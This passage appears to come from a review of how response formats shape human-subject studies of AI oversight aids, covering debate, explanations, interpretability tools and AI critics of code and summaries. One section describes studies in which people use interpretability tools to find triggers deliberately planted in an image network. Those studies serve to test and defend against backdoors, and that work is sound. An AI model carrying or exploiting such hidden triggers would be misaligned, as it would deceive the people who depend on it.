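An aid can also change how often people abstain without giving them accurate information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details largely absent from online text, and a model that nearly always got them wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible strategy.

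In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could request AI advice, which was always wrong, declined only 3%. In a later experiment that did not pay people for accuracy, access to AI advice lowered the rate of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. A forced choice would have shown the fall in accuracy but not the rise in confidence.

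Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With these payments, answering was worthwhile only when they were more than 50% confident. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, those with access to AI still declined only 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. The people with AI were right about 16% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average and would have done better by declining every question.

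Payments made people request advice less often, and accuracy with AI available rose from 11% to 16%. But people still abstained less often than they did without AI, and the effect was about the same when advice appeared automatically. Real aids are usually right more often than this one, so the size of the effect may differ with them.

### Better accuracy with worse probabilities

Recchia and colleagues asked participants for probabilities in their first experiment, where accuracy and probability scores gave opposite results. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants stated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned GPT-3.5 (a 2023 model), and then stated their probabilities again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked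 directly beforehand, but the researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it, as in a one-round debate.

| Final judgement | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments look mildly helpful when measured by accuracy but harmful when measured by the Brier score, and only the Brier score difference was significant (0.046, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.080). Improvement in accuracy over the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. People without the arguments scored significantly below the model's own 75%, while people with them did not, but this comparison does not test the groups against each other.

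#### Which Brier score

Recchia and colleagues do not define their Brier score, but they probably used the version that runs from 0 to 2, which adds the errors for both options. On that version, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and both groups did better than that. On the version that runs from 0 to 1, always saying 50% scores 0.25, and both groups would have done worse than people who ignored the question, even though they were right about 70% of the time. That is possible only if people were, on average, more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

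If the scores use the 0-to-2 version, someone who put 75% on the model's answer every time, without reading the question, would score 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. People who saw both arguments scored almost exactly this. People who did not see them did better, at 0.329, even though they picked the right answer less often than the model did. On the 0-to-1 version, the same strategy would score 0.1875, and both groups would have done much worse than that.

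#### How both results can hold

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, while the Brier score also depends on how far it is from 50%. Suppose people who haven't read the arguments put 86% on their answer when they are right and 70% when they are wrong, while people who have read the arguments for both sides put 72% and 70%. At accuracies of 69% and 73% respectively, these invented confidence levels give Brier scores of about 0.33 and 0.38, close to the real scores. In this example, people who read the arguments are right slightly more often but are much less able to tell when they are right.

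Recchia and colleagues explain the result differently. They point out that accuracy was similar in the two groups, but people without the arguments deferred to the model more confidently, and the model was usually right. This is probably part of the reason, since deferring protects people from rejecting right answers. It cannot be the whole reason if the 0-to-2 version is correct, because putting the same confidence in the model every time gives a score of 0.375 at best. The people who scored 0.329 must have been surer of the model when it was right than when it was wrong. Some had caught it contradicting itself, and sometimes it argued for the right answer in conversation even though it had got the question wrong beforehand.

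In an exploratory analysis, people who had read the arguments for both sides were significantly more accurate than people who had not when the model's original answer was wrong. A supervisor whose main task is to catch errors might therefore prefer to see the arguments, even if the resulting probabilities are less decisive. The evidence for either choice is modest, and Recchia and colleagues call the experiment preliminary in the version of the paper published in 2026.

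In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions, 74% without them, and 73% among 10 people who had no AI help. On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This problem shows up in the probabilities they gave but not in the accuracy figures.

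### Comparing people with the best attainable score

A low score can mean that people used an aid badly or that the aid provided little useful information. To distinguish these, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) recommends comparing people with a rational agent, an imaginary participant who makes the best possible use of the same information. For this comparison, researchers must specify what is uncertain, what participants can do, what information they see, how that information relates to the truth, and how they score each combination of action and outcome.

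In their example, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is late. If d is the probability of a delay, then

expected payment for booking = 0.5 − 1.5d

expected payment for not booking = −0.5 + 1.3d

The two are equal when d is about 36%, so someone who sees a 40% chance of delay should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time. A study that scored people on whether they predicted the delay correctly would count this good decision as an error 60% of the time.

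The same calculation shows how much an oversight aid could help in each response format. Suppose an AI system is right on 75 of 100 two-option questions. An aid sorts the system's answers into 60 reliable ones, of which 57 are right, and 40 doubtful ones, of which 18 are right. A rational agent who knows these rates would score as follows.

| Response format | Best score without the aid | Best score with the aid | Perfect score | Share of the possible improvement |
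|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, number right | 75 | 79 | 100 | 16% |
| Probability, Brier score from 0 to 2 | 0.375 | 0.255 | 0 | 32% |
| Abstention allowed, three points lost per wrong answer | 0 | 48 | 100 | 48% |

In a forced choice, the agent accepts the reliable answers and picks the alternative to the doubtful ones, which gets it only four more answers right. If it can abstain, the agent skips the doubtful questions and gets 57 right and 3 wrong, for 48 points. A forced-choice study would make this aid look almost useless even if people used it perfectly. If people scored 24 points with abstention, they would have gained half of the aid's possible benefit.

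*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines the value of information as how much a person could reduce their expected loss by using a signal optimally. The value therefore depends on the loss function as well as the signal. For AI assistance, the relevant value is that of the AI's signal combined with what the person already knows, because an accurate aid adds nothing if it only repeats what people know.

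Hullman and colleagues list four ways in which people can fall short of the rational agent:

- They start with the wrong idea of how common each outcome is.
- They fail to extract the information in front of them.
- They revise their beliefs too much or too little.
- They choose an action that does not fit their beliefs.

The judges who answered because they disliked seeming indecisive illustrate the last problem. A clearer explanation of the payments might have helped them, but a better debate would not have.

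*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* adds a benchmark that separates trusting an AI too much from trusting it on the wrong questions. The benchmark is a rational agent that accepts the AI's answer in disagreements as often as the participant does, but chooses the best cases in which to accept it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 10 two-option questions, the AI is right on 6, and the evidence makes clear which ones. A rational agent with no limit on how often it accepts the AI's answer gets all 10 right. A person who accepts it nine times can get at most 7 right, by rejecting one of the AI's errors. If they reject a correct answer instead, they get 5. Three of the five lost points come from accepting too often, and two come from rejecting a correct answer instead of an error.

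Few studies meet the requirements for these comparisons. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best response in at least one condition, and only 7 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay people and to evaluate them. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment also lacked enough information. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not that this meant 75%, so someone who treated it as 90% reliable was not necessarily reasoning badly.

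This criticism applies to claims that people are biased or irrational. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that an aid raises accuracy, even if participants never learned how the researchers would score them.

### Whether people can report their confidence

All of this assumes that people can put a number on their beliefs, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment gave yes/no predictions that followed no consistent rule based on their own probabilities. Other people make simple mistakes when entering their answers. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations after which participants had given the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In four of them, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Such a slip loses one point in a forced choice but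 can lose far more under a logarithmic score. Recchia and colleagues treated probabilities below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99% to avoid infinite values in their analysis of log-odds, which also limits the penalty for a slip.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not understand a complicated payment rule, even if it rewards honesty in theory. The usual proof that such a rule rewards honesty also assumes that people want the highest average payment. Someone who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than their true belief to avoid a large loss.

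Researchers can reduce these problems by letting participants practice. In their tutorial, Recchia and colleagues asked people to set a probability bar for a draw from a bag with eight balls marked A and two marked B. They explained in words that a confident wrong answer is much worse than an uncertain one, rather than tying payment to a formula. This explanation is easy to understand, but participants have to guess how much worse a confident error is.

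Asking about confidence may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. When participants in the film experiments were asked for their confidence after every response, those without AI or payments declined 17% of the questions. In the next experiment, which dropped the confidence question, participants in the same condition declined 32%. The researchers had suspected that asking for confidence encouraged guessing. The apparent effect of AI advice on abstention was 16 percentage points with the confidence question and 30 without it, although these were separate experiments with different participants.

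Hullman and colleagues see an important advantage in asking for probabilities under a proper scoring rule, because researchers can later apply other rules to the same answers. They could calculate accuracy, for example, or the score at any abstention threshold. But these calculations show what people would do if they acted on their stated beliefs. The judges who disliked abstaining and Fogliato and colleagues' participants both suggest that people often don't. A study of when supervisors hold back an AI system's answer therefore also has to let them hold it back.

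## Choice tasks for explanations and interpretability tools

In studies of debate, participants usually judge which answer is true. In studies of explanations and interpretability tools, they often answer questions about the AI system instead, such as what it will output or which images activate part of it. Researchers can find the right answers by running the model. But on each task, participants can use shortcuts to score well without much understanding.

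The table illustrates the main tasks with a system that decides on loan applications and, in the last row, a network that recognises images.

| Task | Example question | A way to score well without understanding the system |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the system approve this applicant? | Copy the decision from the explanation, or assume the system will decide correctly |
| Verification | Does refusing this applicant follow from the system's stated rules? | Apply the rules mechanically, even if they are bad rules |
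| Counterfactual prediction | Would the system still refuse this applicant if they earned £5,000 more? | Assume that small changes make no difference |
| Accepting or overriding a recommendation | The system recommends refusal. Would you refuse? | Accept everything from a system that is usually right |
| Picking an image | Which of these two images activates this part of the network? | Rule out the other image |

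### Predicting a model's output

Some explanations make forward simulation trivial. LIME, a popular method, approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple formula and lists the features that mattered most. It also gives an estimated probability for the output, which a participant can copy. Hase and Bansal (2020) prevented this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on others.

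People can also score well at predicting a model's output by simply giving the correct answer. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81% accuracy, so someone who understood every review but knew nothing about the model could predict its output 81% of the time. The researchers chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers this strategy's score to 50%.

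Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. For counterfactual prediction, participants saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. In one item, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model rated both as positive.

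The table shows how much accuracy changed after people saw the explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Explanation method | Forward simulation | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the output) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | −2.6 (±9.6) | +9.5 (±8.6) |
| Decision boundary (edits that would reverse the output) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
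| All four combined | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Prototypes produced a significant gain of 9.5 points on the counterfactual test but none on the forward test, so a researcher who ran only the forward test would not have concluded that they help. But the two results differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the study doesn't establish that the benefit of prototypes depends on the task. The 9.5-point gain was also the only significant result of the ten, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time even if no method helped.

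Memory may explain some of the difference. In the forward test, participants could not look back at the explanations while making predictions, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, they could see the explanation while predicting. The forward test also had no group that studied the examples twice without explanations, so any gain could come partly from the extra study.

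*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies a similar test to models that answer questions about a text. The predictor sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to another question about the same text, first without an explanation and then with one.

Some explanations don't settle what the model will do. In one example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model says that a monkey would not outlive a human because humans live for about 80 years on average. Annotators disagreed about whether this lets someone predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, because the model seems to compare lifespans, while others thought it didn't, because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The paper resolves this by classing a question as unsimulatable if the explanation does not logically imply an answer.

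Hase and Bansal made people predict every output, because a very narrow explanation could score well if people were allowed to skip cases. Suppose an explanation settles 10 of 100 two-option cases and reveals nothing about the rest. People who may skip cases can answer only those 10 and score 100% on the cases they attempt. People who must answer all 100 will have to guess on the other 90 and will score about 55%. The first score shows how reliable the explanation is where it applies, while the second also reflects how rarely it applies.

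### Checking an output against its explanation

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked simulation, verification and counterfactual questions about the same kind of explanation. Participants read rules that supposedly showed how an AI system chose food or medicine for aliens, a subject nobody had prior knowledge of. They had to choose something that would satisfy an alien (simulation), say whether a given recommendation would satisfy it (verification), or say whether its satisfaction would change if one fact about it changed (counterfactual). The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

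People were less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions in all six experiments. Guessing cannot explain this, because a guess was more likely to be right on counterfactual questions, which had two possible answers, than on simulation questions, which let people tick several boxes. Among people who answered correctly, verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation questions, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer.

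The task had much less effect on which explanations seemed easy to use. Each newly defined concept in the rules slowed people down by about six seconds, while repeating a term made little difference. These trends were similar for all three kinds of question, so a designer choosing between two sets of rules would probably have reached the same conclusion with any kind. However, the researchers did not test statistically whether the effect of complexity differed between tasks.

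Everyone in this study had an explanation, so the study tests how easily people can use one set of rules compared with another, not whether rules help them judge an AI system. The rules were correct by design, so a participant could get a perfect score by following them. That would be true even if a rule refused loans to people from a certain neighbourhood. A supervisor has to notice that such a rule is unacceptable, or that the system does not follow the rules it states.

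### Predicting an AI's answer or deciding with its help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to real decisions. Participants saw photos of food and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed similar plates with known fat content or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

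In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after seeing the explanation and the true fat content. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| Task | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer, all questions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI's answer, when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
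| Judging the food, when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food, when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The explanations looked equally good in the prediction task. But when people made their own decisions, they caught significantly more of the AI's errors if they saw similar plates. This difference is the most important result for oversight. People also said they trusted a different type of explanation in each task.

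Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had to study the AI's explanations to predict its answers, whereas those judging the food could ignore them. When 11 other people thought aloud while judging the food, their preferences resembled those from the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them consider the explanations more carefully.

Participants in the prediction task also knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right. They averaged only 64%, which makes the task a doubtful measure of how well they understood the system.

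The two experiments differed in other ways, including pay and whether people knew the true fat content. The researchers did not directly test whether the gap between the explanations varied by task, but they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Showing people similar plates exposed the AI's errors better than showing them lists of ingredients, but it was not necessarily better overall. If people kept responding as they did in the study, the lists would lead to more right answers once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. This estimate depends on the lists' 3-point advantage when the AI was right, which was not statistically significant.

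Explanations raised overall accuracy in this study. People working alone were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% when they had a recommendation and 74% when they had a recommendation and an explanation. Accepting every recommendation would have been at least as accurate.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) found no clear benefit from explanations. The 300 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or whether people had high incomes. AI predictions raised accuracy on the income task, but adding explanations made no significant difference on either task. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help did better than the AI, and 10 of those 14 saw no explanations.

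Alufaisan and colleagues considered whether response format could be why studies disagree about whether explanations help. They point out that two earlier studies that found a benefit, including Buçinca and colleagues', used a simple choice between two answers. Studies that found none asked for values on a scale or let people revise their first choice. But Alufaisan and colleagues also used a two-answer choice and found no benefit, so that format is not enough to make explanations helpful. They suspect that explanations work better with intuitive material, such as photos of food, than with tables of data.

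### Seeing advice at once or answering first

Buçinca et al. and Alufaisan et al. used one-step procedures, in which people see the AI's advice before they give any answer. The judges in Carro et al.'s debates followed a two-step procedure, in which people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. This lets researchers see who changed their mind.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed answers from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered each case alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. They would have done about as well by accepting all of the advice, which was right on 11 of 15 cases (73%).

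When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The rise in accuracy alone does not prove this, because people who switched at random would also improve if the AI was right in most disagreements.

Written explanations seemed especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%). Spillner and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically, and it comes from a small part of the sample.

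To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the incorrect option. Of the participants who saw this explanation, 87% missed the instruction. On that question the AI always agreed with the participant's first answer, and participants generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them. Two-step studies may therefore reveal little about how people use explanations when they have no reason to change their minds.

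Answering first may also change how people treat the advice. Participants who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to switch, perhaps because they had become attached to it. This could protect them from bad advice but make them reject good advice.

Spillner and colleagues cite three earlier studies that compared the procedures more directly. Green and Chen found in 2019 that people made better decisions when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues found in a 2022 study of medical imaging that people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. A 2021 study by Buçinca and others found that designs meant to make people think, including answering first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked these designs less.

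These results suggest that one-step studies tend to show more deference to the AI than two-step studies of the same aid. Less deference improves accuracy only if most of the advice people reject is bad. Spillner and colleagues also collected one-step answers from another 150 people but left them out of this analysis.

### Choosing the image that activates a network

Interpretability researchers often study the units inside image-recognition networks, which each become more active when certain patterns appear. Feature visualisation generates a synthetic image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, to show people what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked them to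 choose which of two new photos would also activate it strongly.

In the main experiment, with 10 people, accuracy was 82% with the tool's synthetic images and close to the chance level of 50% with no example images. It was 92% with ordinary photos, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. The results of a second experiment, with 23 people, also favoured photos.

The researchers deliberately made the choice easy. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that they picked the new photos from those with extremely high or low activations, not at random. If a unit responds to photos of dogs, the choice might be between a dog and a building. A participant could choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, eyes or whole dogs.

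In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked a harder two-option question. Participants saw two copies of one photo, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no aid, so the measured gain fell from about 32 points in the earlier study to 7. Ordinary photos lost their advantage over synthetic images, with accuracy of about 66%. Changing the question therefore changed both the size of the benefit and the ranking of the two aids, even though each task had two options.

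People could score 60% without examples by guessing that the unit responded to the main object and choosing the copy that left it visible. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well several such strategies would work, which is good practice for any choice task. They also repeated the original task online and again found that photos were better, so moving from the laboratory to online participants does not explain the new result.

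*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the easier question to compare networks. Participants scored 83% on units from ResNet-50 and 80% on units from ViT-B/32. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that people were partly succeeding by elimination, so they replaced the strongly activating examples with images that activated the unit only moderately and therefore revealed little about it. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

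Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines from the original scores, leaving gains of about 26 points for ViT-B/32 and 23 for ResNet-50. This reverses the original ranking, but the reversal depends on the method of correction. The usual correction for guessing divides each gain by the largest gain possible above its baseline, which gives 57% for ViT-B/32 and 58% for ResNet-50. The evidence shows that the raw scores are not comparable, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

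Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-option choice with tasks without a distractor. Participants saw example images of a feature (a pattern that a network detects) and either clicked where it would appear in a new photo or described it in writing. The 377 people whose answers counted found features easier to locate in a network trained only to label images than in four newer, general-purpose networks of similar size. On a scale where 50 is chance, the scores were 86 for the older network and 71 to 80 for the newer ones. Written descriptions produced a similar ranking, and the main conclusion held in both formats.

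Even in a clicking task, a person could probably beat chance by always clicking on the main object, because many features respond to objects. Researchers could measure how well this shortcut works by asking some participants to click without seeing any examples.

### Finding a planted trigger

The picking tasks above test whether people can tell what one part of a network responds to. A supervisor is more likely to need to find a fault in the whole system. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether interpretability tools helped people find faults planted in an image-recognition network. Each fault had a trigger that made the network give a particular wrong answer. For example, the network learned to label photos containing a fork as cicadas.

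The 12 triggers were four small pictures pasted into a photo, four visual styles such as jaguar print, and four everyday objects. Nine tools each produced images intended to reveal the triggers. For each trigger, participants saw 10 of these images and chose what they resembled from eight options. The study surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 for each tool and 100 for all the tools combined.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. Chance is 12.5%, so the chance-corrected score is 42%. No tool worked well for the four visual-style triggers. If people only guessed on those, they must have identified about 67% of the other eight to average 49%.

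The 2023 paper warns that multiple choice can make a failed tool look successful. Images from one tool, TABOR, looked essentially like random noise, but the noise sometimes seemed to resemble the correct option more than the others. The researchers had chosen distractors similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, which makes the task harder but doesn't prevent such coincidences.

Recruiting more people would not solve this problem, because all 100 participants saw the same images, and a chance resemblance could lead most of them to the same option. Suppose a useless tool's images happen to resemble one of the eight options for each trigger, and everyone picks it. Such tools would score 12.5% on average, but about 18% of them would score 25% or more across 12 triggers. Only about one in 500 would score 50% or more, so the best method almost certainly gave people real information. But the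 study would need more triggers to separate weak tools from useless ones.

The 2024 competition included a test without answer options. Teams had to name four more triggers in the network that the organisers had kept secret, and they knew which wrong answer each trigger produced. The table shows their guesses.

| Method | Spoon (made the network see a lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Number right |
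|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |

SNAFUE, which searches real photos for possible triggers, had been among the best tools in the multiple-choice study but found only one of the four secret triggers. The 2023 paper had already noted that SNAFUE sometimes finds things that resemble the network's wrong answer instead of the trigger. This may explain the wrong guesses of boxing gloves, which go with punching bags, and a barrel, which looks like a drum. A multiple-choice question that did not offer boxing gloves or a barrel would have hidden this failure.

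The contrast is only suggestive, because much more changed than the response format. The competitors were experts who had often built the tools themselves, not crowdworkers looking at 10 images. They could use any means to find the triggers, so a right answer does not show that the tool alone was enough. The secret triggers were all everyday objects, whereas a third of the original triggers were visual styles that no tool revealed. Overall, the teams named 15 of 20 triggers correctly (75%), well above the best multiple-choice score, even though free response is usually harder.

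Four triggers are also too few to measure a tool's success rate. One right answer out of four is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 81%. A fairer test would show the same images to two groups of crowdworkers, one choosing from eight options and the other typing what they saw. Graders would have to decide in advance which typed answers to accept, just as the organisers had to decide whether "flowerpot" was close enough to "potted plant".

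## Open-ended tasks: finding errors and writing answers

The teams that named secret triggers in an image network had no options to choose from, but they knew that each trigger existed. People who review an AI system's work usually don't know whether there is a flaw to find. An engineer checking a program written by an AI agent, for example, has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with it. Studies that ask people to find flaws therefore resemble much real oversight more closely than studies that ask which of two answers is right.

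When a task has no answer options, participants can't score by ruling out wrong ones, and a blind guess rarely names a real flaw. But they can report as many flaws as they like, including imaginary ones, so the number of real flaws they find doesn't fully measure their performance.

### Precision, recall and severity

Recall is the share of the real flaws that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real flaws:

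recall = flaws found/(flaws found + flaws missed)

precision = flaws found/(flaws found + false alarms)

Suppose an AI-written report contains 10 flaws. Without help, a reviewer finds 4 of them and raises 1 false alarm. With a critic, the reviewer finds 6 and raises 5 false alarms.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 4 | 6 |
| Flaws missed | 6 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1 | 5 |
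| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 55% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). It rises slightly here, but it treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true. Of the six reports the critic added, two were real flaws and four were false alarms, so the critic is worth using only if finding a flaw does more than twice as much good as a false alarm does harm. That probably holds for a security hole in banking software but not for a clumsy sentence.

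Weighting flaws by severity can change the conclusion again. Suppose 2 of the 10 flaws are severe and count for three points each, while the other 8 count for one point each. If the unaided reviewer finds both severe flaws and 2 minor ones, they score 8 out of 14. The aided reviewer gets the same score by finding 1 severe flaw and 5 minor ones, even though unweighted recall is 60% with the aid and 40% without it.

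Signal detection theory is hard to apply when reviewers list the flaws they find in a document. Calculating a false positive rate requires the number of things a reviewer could have wrongly reported, which is undefined for a document. Researchers can calculate the rate if they also ask reviewers for a verdict on each document or claim.

Precision may also be much higher in a study than in real work, because researchers usually test people on material they know is flawed. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of flawed documents and 20% of sound ones. If half of the documents are flawed, 75% of the flags are correct. If only 2% are flawed, 1,000 documents produce 12 correct flags and 196 false ones, so precision falls to 6%.

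### Critiques of summaries and code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked paid workers to write as many different criticisms of short summaries as they could. In one condition, the workers also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who deliberately hid a flaw.

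Workers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The margins of error that Saunders and colleagues give imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 32 points for the gain. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 73% of the criticisms from unaided workers to be valid and 71% of those from aided workers, so precision hardly changed.

Aided workers still raised more false alarms, because they wrote more criticisms. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, based on the percentages. About two in three of the extra criticisms were therefore valid, compared with one in three in the worked example. Most of the extra criticisms were about minor flaws, but workers also found more major and critical flaws.

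In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had reviewers critique AI-written code instead of summaries. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Some started from an AI critic's draft, which they could edit, cut or extend. Other reviewers then rated the finished critiques without knowing who had written them.

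One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's location began with those characters. The critic pointed out that files in another folder whose name began the same way would also pass, which was a real security hole. The critic also complained that the program opened files only for reading, though nobody had asked for anything else. Counting the problems reported would give both comments equal weight.

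People who had the critic's draft wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs than people working alone, missing fewer serious problems. Their critiques also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. The critic alone was about as comprehensive as the human-AI teams but raised more false alarms. People therefore improved the critic's precision but added little to its recall, which fits with their often deleting comments from the drafts but less often adding any.

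The critic also found problems in general assistant answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem in such an answer, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Some of this difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

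#### More issues but no more of the important ones

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI review helps professional developers find issues planted in small programs. Their 29 participants wrote 72 reviews: 24 alone, 24 starting from a review by ChatGPT, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted issue and was presented as AI-generated.

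| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Sentences per review (average) | 16.3 | 27.8 | Not given in the text |

ChatGPT's review appears helpful if a researcher counts all reported issues, but not if they count only the planted ones. Two outside developers also rated the other issues that ChatGPT raised as less severe than the planted ones, with averages of 1.6 and 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3.

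The study was too small to rule out a useful effect of ChatGPT's review on how many planted issues people find. For someone who would find half of them alone, the results are compatible with finding anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the review.

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers added little to them. They kept about 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 issues and reported about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. They reported fewer partly because ChatGPT had already listed issues they would have found, but they also concentrated on the lines of code its review mentioned. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

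#### When the aid changes the response format

In all three studies, the aid supplied text that participants could submit as their own. Unaided participants had to write criticisms from scratch, while aided participants could accept or reject the ones supplied. In Saunders and colleagues' study, workers edited only 15% of the model critiques they adopted.

The measured gain therefore combines better judgement with less need for participants to come up with flaws themselves. A participant who copied every suggestion would raise recall without judging any of them. To separate the two effects, researchers could also score the critic's unedited list. If people with the critic find no more flaws than that list contains and raise just as many false alarms, they have added nothing to the critic's output.

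### The same kind of aid in a choice task

Both teams that developed critics also tried asking people to choose between answers, and both got weaker results. Saunders and colleagues started with this format. Critiques written by people improved workers' accuracy significantly, but the improvement from model critiques was within the margin of error, so the team switched to having workers write criticisms.

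Their answer key may have hidden some of the benefit. It combined the judgements of five people who had no critiques. If a critique revealed a flaw that those five had missed, a worker who acted on it would have been marked wrong.

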